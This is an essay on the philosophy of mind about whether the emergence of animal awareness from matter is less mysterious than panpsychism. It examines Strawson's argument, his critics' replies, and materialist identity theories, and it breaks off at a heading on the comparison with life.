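# The origin of awareness in animals: is emergence from matter less magical than panpsychism?

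## Awareness, matter and the two rival accounts

The origin of awareness in animals is a problem for both the philosophy of mind and evolutionary biology. Animals are made of the same kinds of atoms as rocks and seawater, yet at least some animals feel things. Most materialists hold that matter existed without feeling at first, and that feeling arose once evolution had produced organisms with the right structure. Panpsychists reply that this account skips the most important step, from matter without feeling to matter with it, and that experience in some form was in matter all along.

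The dispute goes back at least to the fifth century BCE, when Anaxagoras denied that anything new could emerge from more basic features of reality and concluded that "everything is in everything", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* recounts. Democritus tried to explain the world as interlocking atoms, found no place among them for sweetness, heat or colour, and declared that these do not really exist. The dispute continued after Darwin, when Ernst Haeckel, one of the first champions of Darwin's theory in Germany, took the kinship of humans with the rest of nature as evidence for panpsychism and was willing to ascribe mental properties to single cells.

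### What awareness means

In this dispute, awareness means any felt experience, however simple, such as the sting of a burn, the smell of mothballs or the sound of a clarinet. The usual criterion comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who proposed in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that an organism has conscious experience if and only if "there is something it is like to be that organism". He meant how things are for the organism itself, not that its experience resembles something familiar.

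Bats find their way by sonar, emitting high-pitched shrieks and judging distance, size and movement from the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic with poor eyesight, but this only tells them what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel assumed that bats have experience, since they are mammals, but thought that humans cannot imagine its particular character. He chose bats over wasps or flounders because people "gradually shed their faith" in animal experience as they move further from mammals. Anyone looking for the origin of awareness has to study these more distant animals, whose experience people are less sure about.

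The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* distinguishes several other things that go by the same names. One is wakefulness, which differs from experience because a dreaming person has experiences while asleep. Another is the ability to perceive and respond to the surroundings, which a very wide range of organisms undisputedly have. A third is self-awareness, which requires a creature to represent its own body, mental states or place in a group. An animal might feel pain without doing any of this. Nagel thought that animals can have experiences without language or any beliefs about those experiences.

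Intelligence is also different from awareness. Nagel remarked that one could describe a robot that behaved exactly like a person but experienced nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but said that we could not establish this by analysing the concept of experience.

Many authors use "consciousness", "phenomenal consciousness" or "sentience" for what is here called awareness. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers reserves "consciousness" for felt experience and instead uses "awareness" for the functions that go with it, such as reacting to information and reporting it.

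### Materialism, dualism and panpsychism

Materialism, also called physicalism, is the view that everything concrete is physical. Most people who accept it also claim that matter at its most basic has no experience. In *Realistic Monism*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson (2006) accepts the first claim and rejects the second, but still calls himself a physicalist. His usage is unusual, because "materialism" normally covers both claims. Materialists and panpsychists disagree only about the second.

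Dualism is the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing. Dualists do not have to explain how matter produces experience, but they must explain how mind and matter interact. If every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, a separate mind seems to play no part in causing what the body does.

Panpsychism is the view that the basic constituents of the physical world have some form of experience. In the usual modern version, human experience is very rich, a horse's is less so, a mouse's even less, and so on down to something like electrons and quarks, whose experience would be unimaginably simple.

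Contemporary panpsychists attribute experience to basic matter, not thought, though critics often caricature them as believing that electrons have hopes and dreams. They need not hold that every object has experience. On their view, a stone's parts have some sort of experience, but the stone itself need not, much as a crowd of people with headaches does not itself have a headache. Some panpsychists instead treat the universe as a whole as the basic thing that has experience. A related view, panprotopsychism, holds that basic matter has some unknown property that is not itself experience but would make the existence of experience intelligible to anyone who understood it.

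### The explanatory gap

Suppose a biologist traces everything that happens when a hook pierces a trout's lip: the receptors that fire, the signals that reach the brain, the thrashing that follows, and the trout's later avoidance of similar bait. Even if this account fully explained what the trout does, it would still leave open whether the hook hurts and, if so, why.

Chalmers uses "easy problems" for questions about how an organism discriminates stimuli, integrates information, directs attention or reports on its own states. They are easy only in the sense that everyone knows the answer would be a mechanism that does the job, though he expects the details to take a century or two. The "hard problem" is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience.

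Chalmers compares consciousness with genes to show why he thinks the problem is unusual. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". It is not a similar mistake to accept that the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information and still ask why this feels like anything. Chalmers raises the same question about Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might explain how a brain joins the colour of an object to its shape, but they don't explain why the joining is felt.

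Philosophers call this apparent failure of physical description the explanatory gap, a term that Chalmers credits to Joseph Levine's work of 1983. Nagel suggested a reason for it. Scientific understanding usually advances by moving away from any particular point of view, so that a Martian without eyes could learn what lightning is. But experience seems to consist in how things are from a point of view, so a method that leaves the point of view behind looks likely to leave out experience. Nagel did not take this to refute materialism, and much of the later argument concerns whether one can infer a gap in nature from a gap in what people can explain.

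### Weak and brute emergence

Materialists who say that awareness "emerged" are using a word with many meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the general idea is that a feature of a whole depends on the parts but is also in some way autonomous from them.

In weak emergence, a feature of the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement. Liquidity is the standard example. No single water molecule is liquid, but at the right temperature a great many of them slide past one another instead of locking into a rigid lattice, and liquidity consists in this sliding. Once someone understands how the molecules behave, nothing about liquidity is left to explain.

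A weakly emergent feature can still be surprising. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the American philosopher Mark Bedau uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each "alive" or "dead". A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. The rules don't describe movement, yet a pattern of five living cells called the glider cycles through four shapes and travels diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. For some other patterns, nobody knows how to predict the long-run behaviour except by running the rules. Bedau reserves the term "weak emergence" for features that can be derived only by such a simulation. A broader sense that includes easier cases is more useful here, because what matters is whether a feature follows from the parts at all, however laborious the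 derivation.

Emergence is brute if nothing about the parts or their arrangement explains why the new feature appears. If awareness emerged this way, a certain arrangement of neurons would be accompanied by pain, but nothing about the neurons or their arrangement would explain why.

A third term, "strong emergence", causes much confusion. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a feature strongly emergent when one could not deduce it, even in principle, from lower-level facts, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear example. He supposes that basic laws of nature, additional to those of physics, tie each brain state to a particular experience, so that an exact duplicate of the brain would have the same experience. The dispute depends partly on whether such a law explains this connection or merely records it as a brute fact.

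### What "magic" can mean

Writers throughout this literature make the accusation of magic, but against quite different targets. Bedau found strong emergence, in which wholes have new causal powers over their own parts, "uncomfortably like magic". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Strawson's *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* describes his complaint against materialists as one about "an unintelligible, magical process". The accusation can mean at least three different things.

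In the mildest sense, calling the step from matter to awareness "magical" means that nobody has yet explained it. Heredity was also unexplained before anyone knew about DNA, and there was nothing magical about it. A step might even stay unexplained for good because it has an explanation that human minds are not equipped to understand.

A much more serious charge is that the step from matter to awareness has no explanation, because there is no reason in the nature of things why it happens. Neither more research nor a better mind could find one. This is brute emergence, and Strawson argues that the usual materialist account is committed to it.

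Magic may also mean breaking the laws of physics. If awareness, when it first appeared, had begun to move particles in ways physics does not allow, physics would be wrong about what happens inside animals. *Panpsychism* reports the philosopher David Papineau's argument that neuroscience and cell biology show no sign of such powers. This counts against some kinds of emergence but not against brute emergence, since happening for no reason and breaking physical law are separate charges. Chalmers describes a world in which experience is a new basic quality that does not affect how matter moves. Every particle in that world obeys physics, but experience might still appear for no reason.

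Materialists and panpsychists mainly disagree about whether there is a reason why matter would give rise to awareness. Both sides admit that they currently lack the explanation, and most want to leave physics as it is.

### When it could have happened

On the materialist account, awareness began at some point in time, or at several points if it evolved more than once. The earliest possible date is the origin of the first cells. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody et al., 2024) estimates that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago. The estimate uses a molecular clock, which converts genetic differences between living species into the time since they separated. The reconstructed ancestor already had around 2,600 proteins, so the first cells must be older. The evidence in rocks is more recent. *What the earliest evidence for life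 tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports tenuous signs of life from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs from about 3.5 billion years ago.

Animals appeared roughly three and a half billion years after that common ancestor. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) places the origin of animals between about 800 and 700 million years ago. The oldest unambiguous animal fossils are only 574 million years old, although chemical traces that probably come from sponges date back about 650 million years. *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* reports a younger estimate from Carlisle and colleagues, who put the origin at 613 to 593 million years ago.

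The estimates differ so much because a molecular clock needs an upper limit, a date before which there were no animals. Researchers usually take this date from rocks that should have preserved animals but contain none. Lole Durbin and colleagues found that one such deposit, in Mongolia, dates from about 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. A single deposit without animals is therefore weak evidence that there were none anywhere. This counts against the younger limits, though they concede that the older ones are uncertain too.

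Nervous systems evolved either with the first animals or after them. Sponges have no neurons, but jellyfish and their relatives do, as do the bilaterians, the group of animals with a left and a right side that includes insects, octopuses and humans. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* describes the neurons of these two groups as almost certainly inherited from a common ancestor. It is unclear whether the neurons of comb jellies share that origin.

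The date of that ancestor is also uncertain. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* dates the split between the two lines to more than 650 million years ago, while *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* places early neural systems in the late Ediacaran, the period just before the Cambrian. The late date is hard to reconcile with the older estimates for animals as a whole. The first nervous systems were probably nerve nets, loose meshes of neurons with no brain, and they may have arisen to coordinate a body of many cells.

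The Cambrian began 538.8 million years ago, according to strati.ch's *Cambrian* entry. The New York State Museum's *New Divisions of Ancient Geologic Time* describes the period as an evolutionary explosion of many-celled life, when the modern groups of marine animals originated.

Panpsychists can accept all of these dates and deny only that awareness itself began at any of them. They must still identify when the tiny experiences of matter first amounted to an animal's experience.

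### The comparative question

Materialists can make the same accusation against panpsychism. Even if every particle in a fish has a little experience, it does not obviously follow that the fish has any. The problem of explaining how small experiences could make up one larger one is known as the combination problem. The British philosopher Philip Goff, who later defended a form of panpsychism himself, objected to Strawson that panpsychism also involves brute emergence, "arguably just as unintelligible" as the kind Strawson condemns.

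Each side accuses the other of an unexplained leap. The materialist goes from no experience to some, and the panpsychist goes from many minute experiences to the single experience of an animal. Showing that one leap is mysterious does not show that the other is less so. The question is whether either side can give a reason for its leap and, if neither can, which side takes less on trust.

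## The argument that emergence without a reason is magic

Strawson aimed his argument at materialists who accept that experience is real. He did not try to prove materialism. As he explained in *Panpsychism?* (2006), his long reply to the philosophers who commented on his paper, he assumed it for the sake of argument and asked what else a materialist then has to believe. His answer was panpsychism, by roughly these steps:

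1. Experience is real.
2. Everything concrete is physical, so experience is physical.
3. Physical things consist entirely of basic constituents, whether these turn out to be particles, fields, strings or something else.
4. If experience emerges from those constituents, it depends wholly on them.
5. There must then be something about the constituents in virtue of which experience emerges.
6. Nothing about constituents that are wholly without experience could play this part.
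7. So at least some of the basic constituents have experience.

Strawson thinks nothing is more certain than the reality of experience. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that there only seems to be felt experience. Strawson replied that if someone seems to be having a rich experience of a Beethoven quartet, they are having that experience, whatever brain process lies behind it.

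He uses "physical" in a less familiar way, to mean whatever general kind of thing tables, chairs and experiences are. He accepts that pain is just neurons firing, but thinks there is much more to neurons than physics and neurophysiology can record. Physicists have no terms for experience, so a description of a neuron in their terms would leave out the pain.

Most materialists also believe that basic matter has no experience, and Strawson argues against this belief. Anyone who holds it and thinks that experience is real and physical has to say that experience emerges when matter without experience comes together in the right way.

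Suppose a trout's pain emerges from its neurons. If some aspect of the pain came from somewhere else, the pain would not emerge from the neurons alone. Strawson infers that something about the neurons, and nothing else, must make the pain arise and give it all its features. He sometimes says that the connection must be intelligible to God, meaning that there must be a reason for it, even if no one could ever grasp that reason.

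These steps lead only to the conclusion that some basic things have experience, which Strawson calls micropsychism. To reach panpsychism, he adds that nature is probably uniform at its most basic level. He thinks a world in which only some basic things had experience would be hard to tell apart from a dualist one. He would bet on this uniformity but does not claim to prove it.

### Liquids, heated oil and points without size

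Strawson agrees with materialists that the emergence of liquidity isn't mysterious, and he adds a similar example. Heating a thin layer of viscous oil evenly from below turns its smooth surface into an array of hexagonal cells of moving fluid, called Bénard convection cells. Surface tension, viscosity and the other forces on the molecules explain the whole pattern.

Strawson thinks both explanations work because they stay within one family of concepts. Molecules have shape, size, mass, charge, position and motion, and a liquid or a hexagonal cell of oil is a matter of these same properties on a larger scale. He thinks people are confusing liquidity with how liquids look and feel if they still wonder how something wet could come from molecules that are not wet.

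Pain does not seem to belong to this family. Combining any number of facts about mass, charge and position seems to yield only more facts of the same kind. So Strawson looked for a comparison in which the whole differs from its parts as much as pain differs from moving particles.

Strawson invented a thinker called pseudo-Boscovich, after Roger Boscovich, an eighteenth-century physicist who held that matter consists of points. Pseudo-Boscovich claims that the basic things in nature are mathematical points with no size, and that they make up things with size when they stand in the right relations. Strawson rejects this as absurd, and he thinks it is just as absurd to claim that experience comes from things that have none.

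The comparison is not very secure. Strawson imagines a critic objecting that, on one widely held view of particles, it is scientific orthodoxy that things with size arise from things without it. Two points a metre apart also span a metre, so it is not obvious that a collection of points must lack size. Strawson replies that nothing concrete could exist at a point, because there would be no room for it, and that anything with a field already takes up space.

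Strawson then considers a more extreme case, in which things that are not in space at all combine to make something spatial. This removes the distances between the points, but he admits that he knows "almost nothing" about such matters and notes that some physicists have serious reasons to doubt that spacetime is fundamental.

Strawson says that if space did turn out to emerge from something non-spatial, this would only show that he had picked the wrong comparison, because the divide between experience and non-experience is deeper than any other. But if a real case of such emergence would not count against his conclusion, a supposedly impossible case cannot do much to support it, so his examples illustrate his view without giving an independent reason to believe it.

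### Why Strawson calls it a miracle

If emergence is brute, by definition nothing about the neurons accounts for the pain. Strawson concludes that brute emergence is "a miracle every time it occurs". The miracle would happen with every pain in every animal, not just in the first animal that ever felt anything, because there would be no more reason for today's pain than for the first.

He also thinks that brute emergence contradicts itself. Philosophers who believe in emergence normally assume supervenience, which means that the same physical arrangement always comes with the same experience. Brute emergence would therefore be perfectly regular. But the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so brute emergence, as a miracle, would have to both follow a law and violate one.

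This second argument is weak, because something can lack a reason without breaking a law. A defender of brute emergence can therefore reject the word "miracle". Strawson's original complaint still holds, because nothing about the neurons would explain the pain.

He also warns that "Brutality rules out nothing." If things can emerge for no reason, he asks, what stops dross from turning into gold, concrete things from coming out of abstract ones, or positive numbers from adding up to a negative one? The number case is not comparable, because arithmetic already excludes it. People reject the idea of dross turning into gold because everything they have observed about metals counts against it. Accepting one brute law on good evidence does not commit anyone to accepting others without evidence.

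### Brute properties and brute laws

Strawson allows, for the sake of argument, that basic things have their basic properties for no reason. An electron, for example, might simply have the charge it has. But he does not allow that emergence can happen for no reason. This can look like a double standard, especially since a panpsychist may want to count the experience of basic matter among these unexplained properties.

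His defence is that "emergence" is a claim about where something comes from. If an electron's charge is basic, it does not come from anything, so it has no source that ought to explain it. But to say that pain emerges from neurons is to say that it comes from them, and it is hard to see what this could mean if pain merely occurred wherever the neurons were and nothing about them had any bearing on it.

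A follower of Hume can answer that all causes are like this. If we keep asking why a struck match lights, we eventually reach laws that have no explanation. If like charges repel for no deeper reason, then perhaps certain brains feel pain for no deeper reason too, and it would be arbitrary to call only one of these magic.

Strawson agrees that every explanation ends somewhere, but he denies that Hume thought nothing in a cause produces its effect. Hume wrote that "to consider the matter a priori, any thing may produce any thing", and Strawson emphasizes the opening words. On his reading, reasoning alone cannot tell us what will cause what, but something in the cause may still be responsible for the effect. Strawson himself believes that a thing's causal powers are part of its nature, so that like charges repel because of what charge is.

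The origin of awareness depends less on what Hume meant than on which view of causation is true. If causation is only regularity, pain follows from brain activity as intelligibly as any effect follows from its cause, and Strawson's complaint applies to all of physics.

If causes do have powers, materialists can say that one of the basic properties of basic matter is a power to give rise to experience when the matter is suitably arranged. Strawson has agreed that basic properties may be brute, so he cannot object merely that there is no reason why matter has this one.

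However, a materialist is supposed to think that pain is the brain activity itself, not a further thing that the activity produces, as striking a match produces a flame. Strawson argues that if matter produced experience as something distinct from itself, and experience is physical, then new physical stuff would appear whenever an animal felt anything, which would violate the conservation of energy. The point about energy is doubtful, because a new property need not add energy. But he is right that brute laws have no obvious place between a thing and what it consists of. For example, eleven cricketers can make up a team without a law of nature linking them to it.

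So the asymmetry is justified against someone who claims that experience consists entirely of matter that has no experience. It is much less convincing against someone who proposes a basic law connecting brains with experience, because that person no longer claims that the neurons alone account for the pain.

### "Proto-experiential" matter

Materialists might try to supply the missing reason by saying that matter is suited to forming experience even though it has none itself. Water molecules are not liquid, but one could call them "proto-liquid" because they form a liquid in the right conditions. Perhaps particles are "proto-experiential" in the same way.

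Strawson replies that something about the particles must make them suitable for making up experience. If this is already a simple kind of experience, the materialist has conceded the main point to the panpsychist. If it is not, the original problem returns, because nobody has said how something wholly without experience could be suited to making up experience. Liquidity does not raise this problem because we can say what makes water molecules suitable for it. They attract one another and move in certain ways, and liquidity is the same sort of thing.

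This dilemma works well against anyone who offers "proto-experiential" as an explanation, but less well against panprotopsychists, who do not claim to know what the suitable property is. To refute them, Strawson would have to show that no property could give rise to experience without itself being experience. At this point in the paper, he asks how any property could, then remarks, "This is the unargued intuition again."

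He runs into similar trouble with neutral monism, the view that mind and matter are both forms of something more basic. If everything, including experience, ultimately consists of unknown properties, which Strawson labels Z, a neutral monist could say that experience comes from non-experience as naturally as liquids come from molecules, since both experience and what it comes from are Z.

Strawson answers that a good explanation of liquidity shows that no really new properties are involved. He says a good explanation of experience would have to show the same, which would mean that experience was there all along. But nobody infers from the explanation of liquidity that single molecules are liquid. The explanation shows that a liquid and its molecules have properties of the same general kind. By analogy, experience and what it emerges from would also have properties of the same general kind,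 and this kind might not be experience.

He also objects that neutral monism reduces experience to a mere appearance, which he says is impossible because there can be no appearance without experience. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks experience is unreal. But one can say that something has a deeper nature without calling it unreal, as chemists do when they say that water is H2O.

### Where the argument rests on intuition

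Strawson is open about how much he takes for granted. He says that the experiential "can't" emerge from the wholly non-experiential, and that he has "nothing more to say" to anyone who questions the word "can't". He calls his rejection of the emergence of space an *argumentum a visceris*, an argument from the gut. In his reply to the commentators, he says that his whole case against radical emergence is "the exercise and articulation of an intuition", and that he isn't trying to convince anyone.

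He thinks the intuition has other support, chiefly from simplicity. He also suspects that denying it amounts to saying that experience is a form of non-experience, which sounds like a plain contradiction. But he concedes that the two claims look different, and he does not show that one leads to the other.

The reply also contains an argument that doesn't use the word "emergence". Its first premises are that there is only one fundamental kind of reality and that experience exists and is of that kind, from which it follows that all reality is experiential. A further premise is that nothing experiential can also be non-experiential, so there is no non-experiential reality. This conclusion is stronger than that of the original paper, which allowed matter to have both experiential and non-experiential features.

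But a materialist who believes in emergence would deny that experience is fundamental. Strawson marks this premise as "obvious", on the grounds that experience certainly exists. Liquids certainly exist too, and they aren't fundamental. The existence of experience shows that it is fundamental only if one is already convinced that it could not come from anything else.

The argument is worth taking seriously even though it rests on an intuition. Many people feel that explaining pain is unlike explaining liquidity, and materialists need to explain why. But the conclusion is no more certain than the intuition, and people once had a similar intuition about life, though Strawson rejects the comparison.

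### McGinn on what "physical" means and where experience comes from

Seventeen commentaries appeared with Strawson's paper. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, only David Skrbina, a historian of panpsychism, welcomed the paper as a breakthrough.

The British philosopher Colin McGinn agreed that emergence cannot be brute, but he rejected much of the rest of Strawson's argument. He complained that Strawson "simply wants to call experiences physical", as someone might want to call ocean waves spiritual. By the same method, McGinn said, one could declare that "physical" names a kind that includes bodies, minds and numbers.

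Strawson conceded that it was time to drop the word "physical" once and for all, as McGinn recommended, and to speak of experiential and non-experiential reality instead. He also accepted that physicalism entails panpsychism only if one adds that experience cannot emerge from non-experience and that all matter is fundamentally the same kind of stuff. Without the word "physical", his second premise becomes the claim that there is only one basic kind of stuff. He assumes this without arguing for it, so a dualist has no reason to accept the argument.

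McGinn also asked why experience must emerge from anything. Someone could hold that it is a basic feature of the universe, like space and time, which "just becomes attached to brains" once they are complex enough. Fiona Macpherson, another commentator, made a similar suggestion. On this view, awareness could still have arrived late in evolution, with the first sufficiently complex brain. But it would not have emerged from that brain's matter, so a ban on brute emergence would not rule out this view.

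Strawson replies partly that he was arguing against materialists who believe that the facts about the smallest things determine all other facts, a view the philosopher Sam Coleman named "smallism". McGinn's suggestion is inconsistent with smallism, so it was not Strawson's target.

Strawson also rejects the idea that a property can become attached to an object. Following Descartes, he thinks an object's properties are its way of existing, not things that a separate object carries. If experience were a basic property, completely different in kind from the brain's other properties, then in his view there would be two substances rather than one brain with an extra feature, and McGinn's suggestion would be old-fashioned dualism.

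This second answer will persuade only those who share Strawson's view of objects, but McGinn's suggestion has a problem of its own. Nothing about a brain of the required complexity explains why experience attaches to it and not to a slightly simpler one. The suggestion doesn't use the word "emergence", but there is still no reason why awareness appeared when it did.

### Rosenthal, Stoljar and what nobody knows yet

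David Rosenthal, an American philosopher, doubted that Strawson could know what matter without experience cannot do. He argued that we don't yet know the laws that govern when conscious experiences occur, so it is no surprise that we cannot see how they emerge from the nervous system. Once we know the laws, their emergence may seem no stranger than the liquidity of water.

Rosenthal also rejected the idea that physicists know only the abstract structure of matter, and offered mass, spin and charge as counterexamples. Strawson replied that nobody knows what these properties are in themselves, beyond what mathematics can express.

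They disagree about experience in the opposite way. Rosenthal holds that two people who can tell apart all the same colours automatically have the same mental quality when they see red. Strawson thinks this describes the structure of colour experience but leaves out what red is like. He compares Rosenthal's claim to saying that two objects with the same topology must have the same shape. A doughnut and a mug with one handle have the same topology, because one could in principle be stretched into the other without tearing, but they have different shapes. Strawson conceded that Rosenthal could make the converse move against him.

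Daniel Stoljar raised the worry about ignorance again in his commentary, accusing Strawson of contradicting himself. Strawson says that we are profoundly ignorant of what matter is like in itself, which is why he thinks it could be experiential. But he also claims to know that non-experiential matter could never give rise to experience. Someone so ignorant of the possible natures of matter does not seem to be in a position to know this.

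Strawson accepted that the two claims would be inconsistent if our ignorance were total, but said he had never claimed that it was. He admitted he could not prove that there are no unknown non-experiential facts from which experience would follow. However, he thought critics who appealed to such facts were simply dismissing his considerations and came close to saying that "not-P" might entail "P".

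Strawson is right that a person can be ignorant of something's nature and still know what it cannot be. Someone who is told that a sealed envelope contains an even number greater than two can tell that the number is not prime without knowing which number it is. But they can tell because a proof covers every even number greater than two, and Strawson has no such proof about every possible kind of non-experiential matter. The emergence of experience is also not much like deriving "P" from "not-P", since non-liquid molecules make up liquids.

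The British philosopher Peter Simons thought Strawson's argument works if one accepts its case against radical emergence, but he did not think anyone was yet entitled to accept that case. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as calling it "presumptuous" to conclude that natural emergence is impossible merely because we cannot currently see how it would happen.

Strawson believes both that consciousness is fundamental and that there is no free will. In a later paper, Stoljar traces both beliefs to the same habit of underestimating the world and overestimating how well we understand it.

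### Later changes of view

The volume containing Strawson's paper and the commentaries appeared in an expanded edition in 2024. The bookseller Blackwell's mentions seven new postscripts, and Strawson's CV on PhilPeople lists a new postscript by him. His book *Stuff, Quality, Structure*, also from 2024, develops the sort of metaphysics he had used against McGinn. In his review of the book, David Builes (2026) describes an "identity metaphysics" in which many supposedly fundamental distinctions are only different ways of conceiving the same thing.

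Goff objected in 2006 that panpsychism also needs brute emergence, but he has since changed his mind about panpsychism. *Why philosophers get panpsychism badly wrong*, an informal blog post, reports that he once considered the combination problem fatal. It also reports that in the new edition he talks of replacing a particle view of reality with a field view, but doesn't develop the idea. His change of mind concerns whether small experiences could make up a larger one, so it gives materialists no new reason to accept Strawson's claim that experience could not have come from matter that lacked it.

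## Materialist answers: identity, fundamental laws and the comparison with life

Strawson's complaint applies to anyone who says that pain comes from neurons but cannot say what about the neurons produces it. Many materialists answer that pain is a brain process, rather than something that comes from one. Others expect science to find the missing explanation eventually, as it did for life, or accept a basic law that links brains to experience with no deeper explanation. Illusionists deny that felt experience exists and try to explain why people are so sure that it does.

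### Pain as a brain process

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had defended the identity theory since the 1950s, and he restated it in his reply to Strawson, *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson* (Smart, 2006). He holds that experiences are brain processes, and that since the processes exist, the experiences must too. He denies only that they have non-physical properties.

Papineau develops the view in more detail. His stock example, in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry slow, burning pain. He uses the example only for convenience, and leaves open that pain may be a more general property that C-fibres realise in humans and something else realises in octopuses.

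Scientists would have to discover such an identity, as they discovered that water is H2O. Part of the evidence is that certain experiences occur together with certain brain processes. The rest is an argument about causes. If nerves and muscles are enough to pull a hand off a hot stove, and pain also moves the hand, the simplest conclusion is that pain is part of that physical cause. Pär Sundström, a critic of Papineau, writes in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* that this argument convinced Papineau and many other philosophers.

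If this is right, awareness began without any step beyond the physical ones. Water first appeared when hydrogen and oxygen combined in the right way, and nobody thinks a further event turned the H2O into water. Similarly, pain would have appeared when an animal's nerves first worked in a certain way, with no further event to turn the firing into a feeling.

Papineau adds that it makes no sense to ask why an identity holds. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may ask why he used two names, but not why he was Clemens, because there was only ever one man and he could not have been anyone else.

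Yet people who have heard all this still want to know why C-fibre firing hurts. Papineau thinks they ask because they have not really accepted the identity, even if they are materialists. These materialists say that the brain "generates" experience or "gives rise to" it. Such phrases describe experience as a separate product of the brain, as smoke is of fire, but if the identity holds, experience is a brain process in the same way that water is H2O.

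Papineau also appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like people but feel nothing. The idea seems coherent to most materialists at first, though on reflection they conclude that zombies are impossible. Nobody who knows that Cicero and Tully were the same man has the same first reaction to the suggestion that Cicero might have existed without Tully. Papineau infers that materialists only half believe their own theory.

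### Why the identity feels false

Materialists usually explain the gap as one between two ways of thinking about the same thing. People think of water as the colourless, tasteless liquid that fills rivers and expands when it freezes. Someone with a complete physical account of the world could search it for whatever fits that description, and would find H2O. But people who have been in pain can think of it directly, in terms of how it feels, using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept. This concept contains no description to match, so nobody could use it to find pain in the physical account, however complete.

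Papineau agrees that people have such concepts but doubts that the missing derivation is what troubles them. Nobody can derive from physics that today is Tuesday, yet nobody finds this mysterious. He proposes a different explanation, which he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When people think about the experience of seeing red, they often see or imagine something red. When they think about activity in V4, a part of the brain's visual cortex, they have no such colour experience. The second thought therefore seems to leave the experience out, but it can refer to the experience without producing it.

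Sundström objected that this explanation predicts too much. Suppose John is looking at a tomato, and someone claims that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience. The first half of the claim may also call up a red image while the second half doesn't, but nobody feels that the two experiences must be different. Papineau replies that people may imagine red in both halves or in neither, and he would like this tested.

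The rival explanations have similar problems. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that humans are born with separate mental systems for thinking about minds and about physical objects. Papineau argues that this would make people dualists about all mental states, yet hardly anyone finds it mysterious that a brain could store the unspoken belief that Jack stole the tarts. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk suggests that the brain keeps its concepts of experience and its concepts of matter in different places and cannot merge them. But concepts of the colours of objects are presumably stored in the sensory areas, as concepts of experience are, and people don't obviously resist the claim that redness is a way of reflecting light.

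So materialists have several accounts of why the identity feels false, and none is secure. Papineau says this need not worry them, because people go on feeling that the ground is motionless long after they learn that the Earth moves. He also argues that the dualist feeling is no evidence for dualism. If physical causes account for everything that people say and believe, a non-physical experience could not make them believe in dualism, and they would believe in it just as firmly if it were false.

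This last argument works only against someone who thinks that experience has no effects. Strawson thinks that experience is the stuff that does the causing in a brain, so on his view people's conviction that experience is real could come from experience itself. He also reports that he no longer finds it hard to believe that his experience of red just is a patch of neural activity. That is some evidence against Papineau's suspicion that resistance to such identities is built into human minds, although Strawson's identity is easier to accept because he thinks that neurons are experiential to begin with.

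### Where water and pain differ

Joseph Levine, who named the explanatory gap, pointed out that identifying pain with C-fibre firing leaves something unexplained that identifying water with H2O does not. Once chemists know that water is H2O, they can explain what people already knew about it, such as why it freezes, boils and dissolves salt. If pain is C-fibre firing, biologists can likewise explain why injury causes pain and why pain makes animals pull away. But they still cannot explain why pain hurts, which is what everyone already knew about it.

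Papineau argues that a derivation from physics would explain nothing that a plain identity leaves unexplained. He is right that the identity itself needs no reason, but a derivation also lets people check that nothing has been left out. A chemist can derive everything that water does from its molecules. Nobody can derive the feeling of pain from the firing of neurons, so the claim that they are identical has to rest on other evidence. If they are identical, nothing is missing. But the comparison with water cannot show that they are, because so far only water's behavior has been derived in this way.

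In *Comments on Galen Strawson* (2006), Papineau doubted that the mind has any way to "capture" a thing apart from referring to it. Strawson himself objects that people know pain by being in pain, not by referring to it or forming a concept of it. As he puts it, "the having is the knowing". If he is right, a person knows something of what pain is before having any thoughts about it, and theories about concepts leave out this earlier knowledge.

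Strawson doesn't claim that this knowledge is complete. As a panpsychist he can't, because he thinks a pain may consist of countless smaller experiences that the sufferer never notices. Materialists can then ask why, if pain can have a hidden nature made of tiny experiences, it couldn't have one made of something that isn't experience at all. Strawson's only reply is his conviction that experience could not be made of such stuff.

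The identity claim also separates the two camps less than it first seems to. Strawson accepts the identity and denies only that neuroscience describes everything about neurons. Identity works in both directions, and he quotes the philosopher Timothy Sprigge's remark that anything in favour of the identity theory is also evidence for panpsychism. That goes too far, because the identity is neutral about whether an electron has experience. The argument from causes is also neutral, because it counts against a separate mind that pushes matter about, which panpsychists don't believe in either. In *Can a Physicalist be a Panpsychist?* (2017), a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff says he was surprised to hear Papineau express sympathy for panpsychism in a public debate, although Papineau had not given up the identity claim.

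Which identity is true also matters for the history of animals. If pain is a process specific to the nerves of vertebrates, octopuses have never felt it. If pain is a more general state, caused by injury and leading to avoidance, it is probably much older and more widespread. Humans have both the specific process and the general state, so researchers cannot tell from correlations in human brains which of the two is pain.

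### The comparison with life

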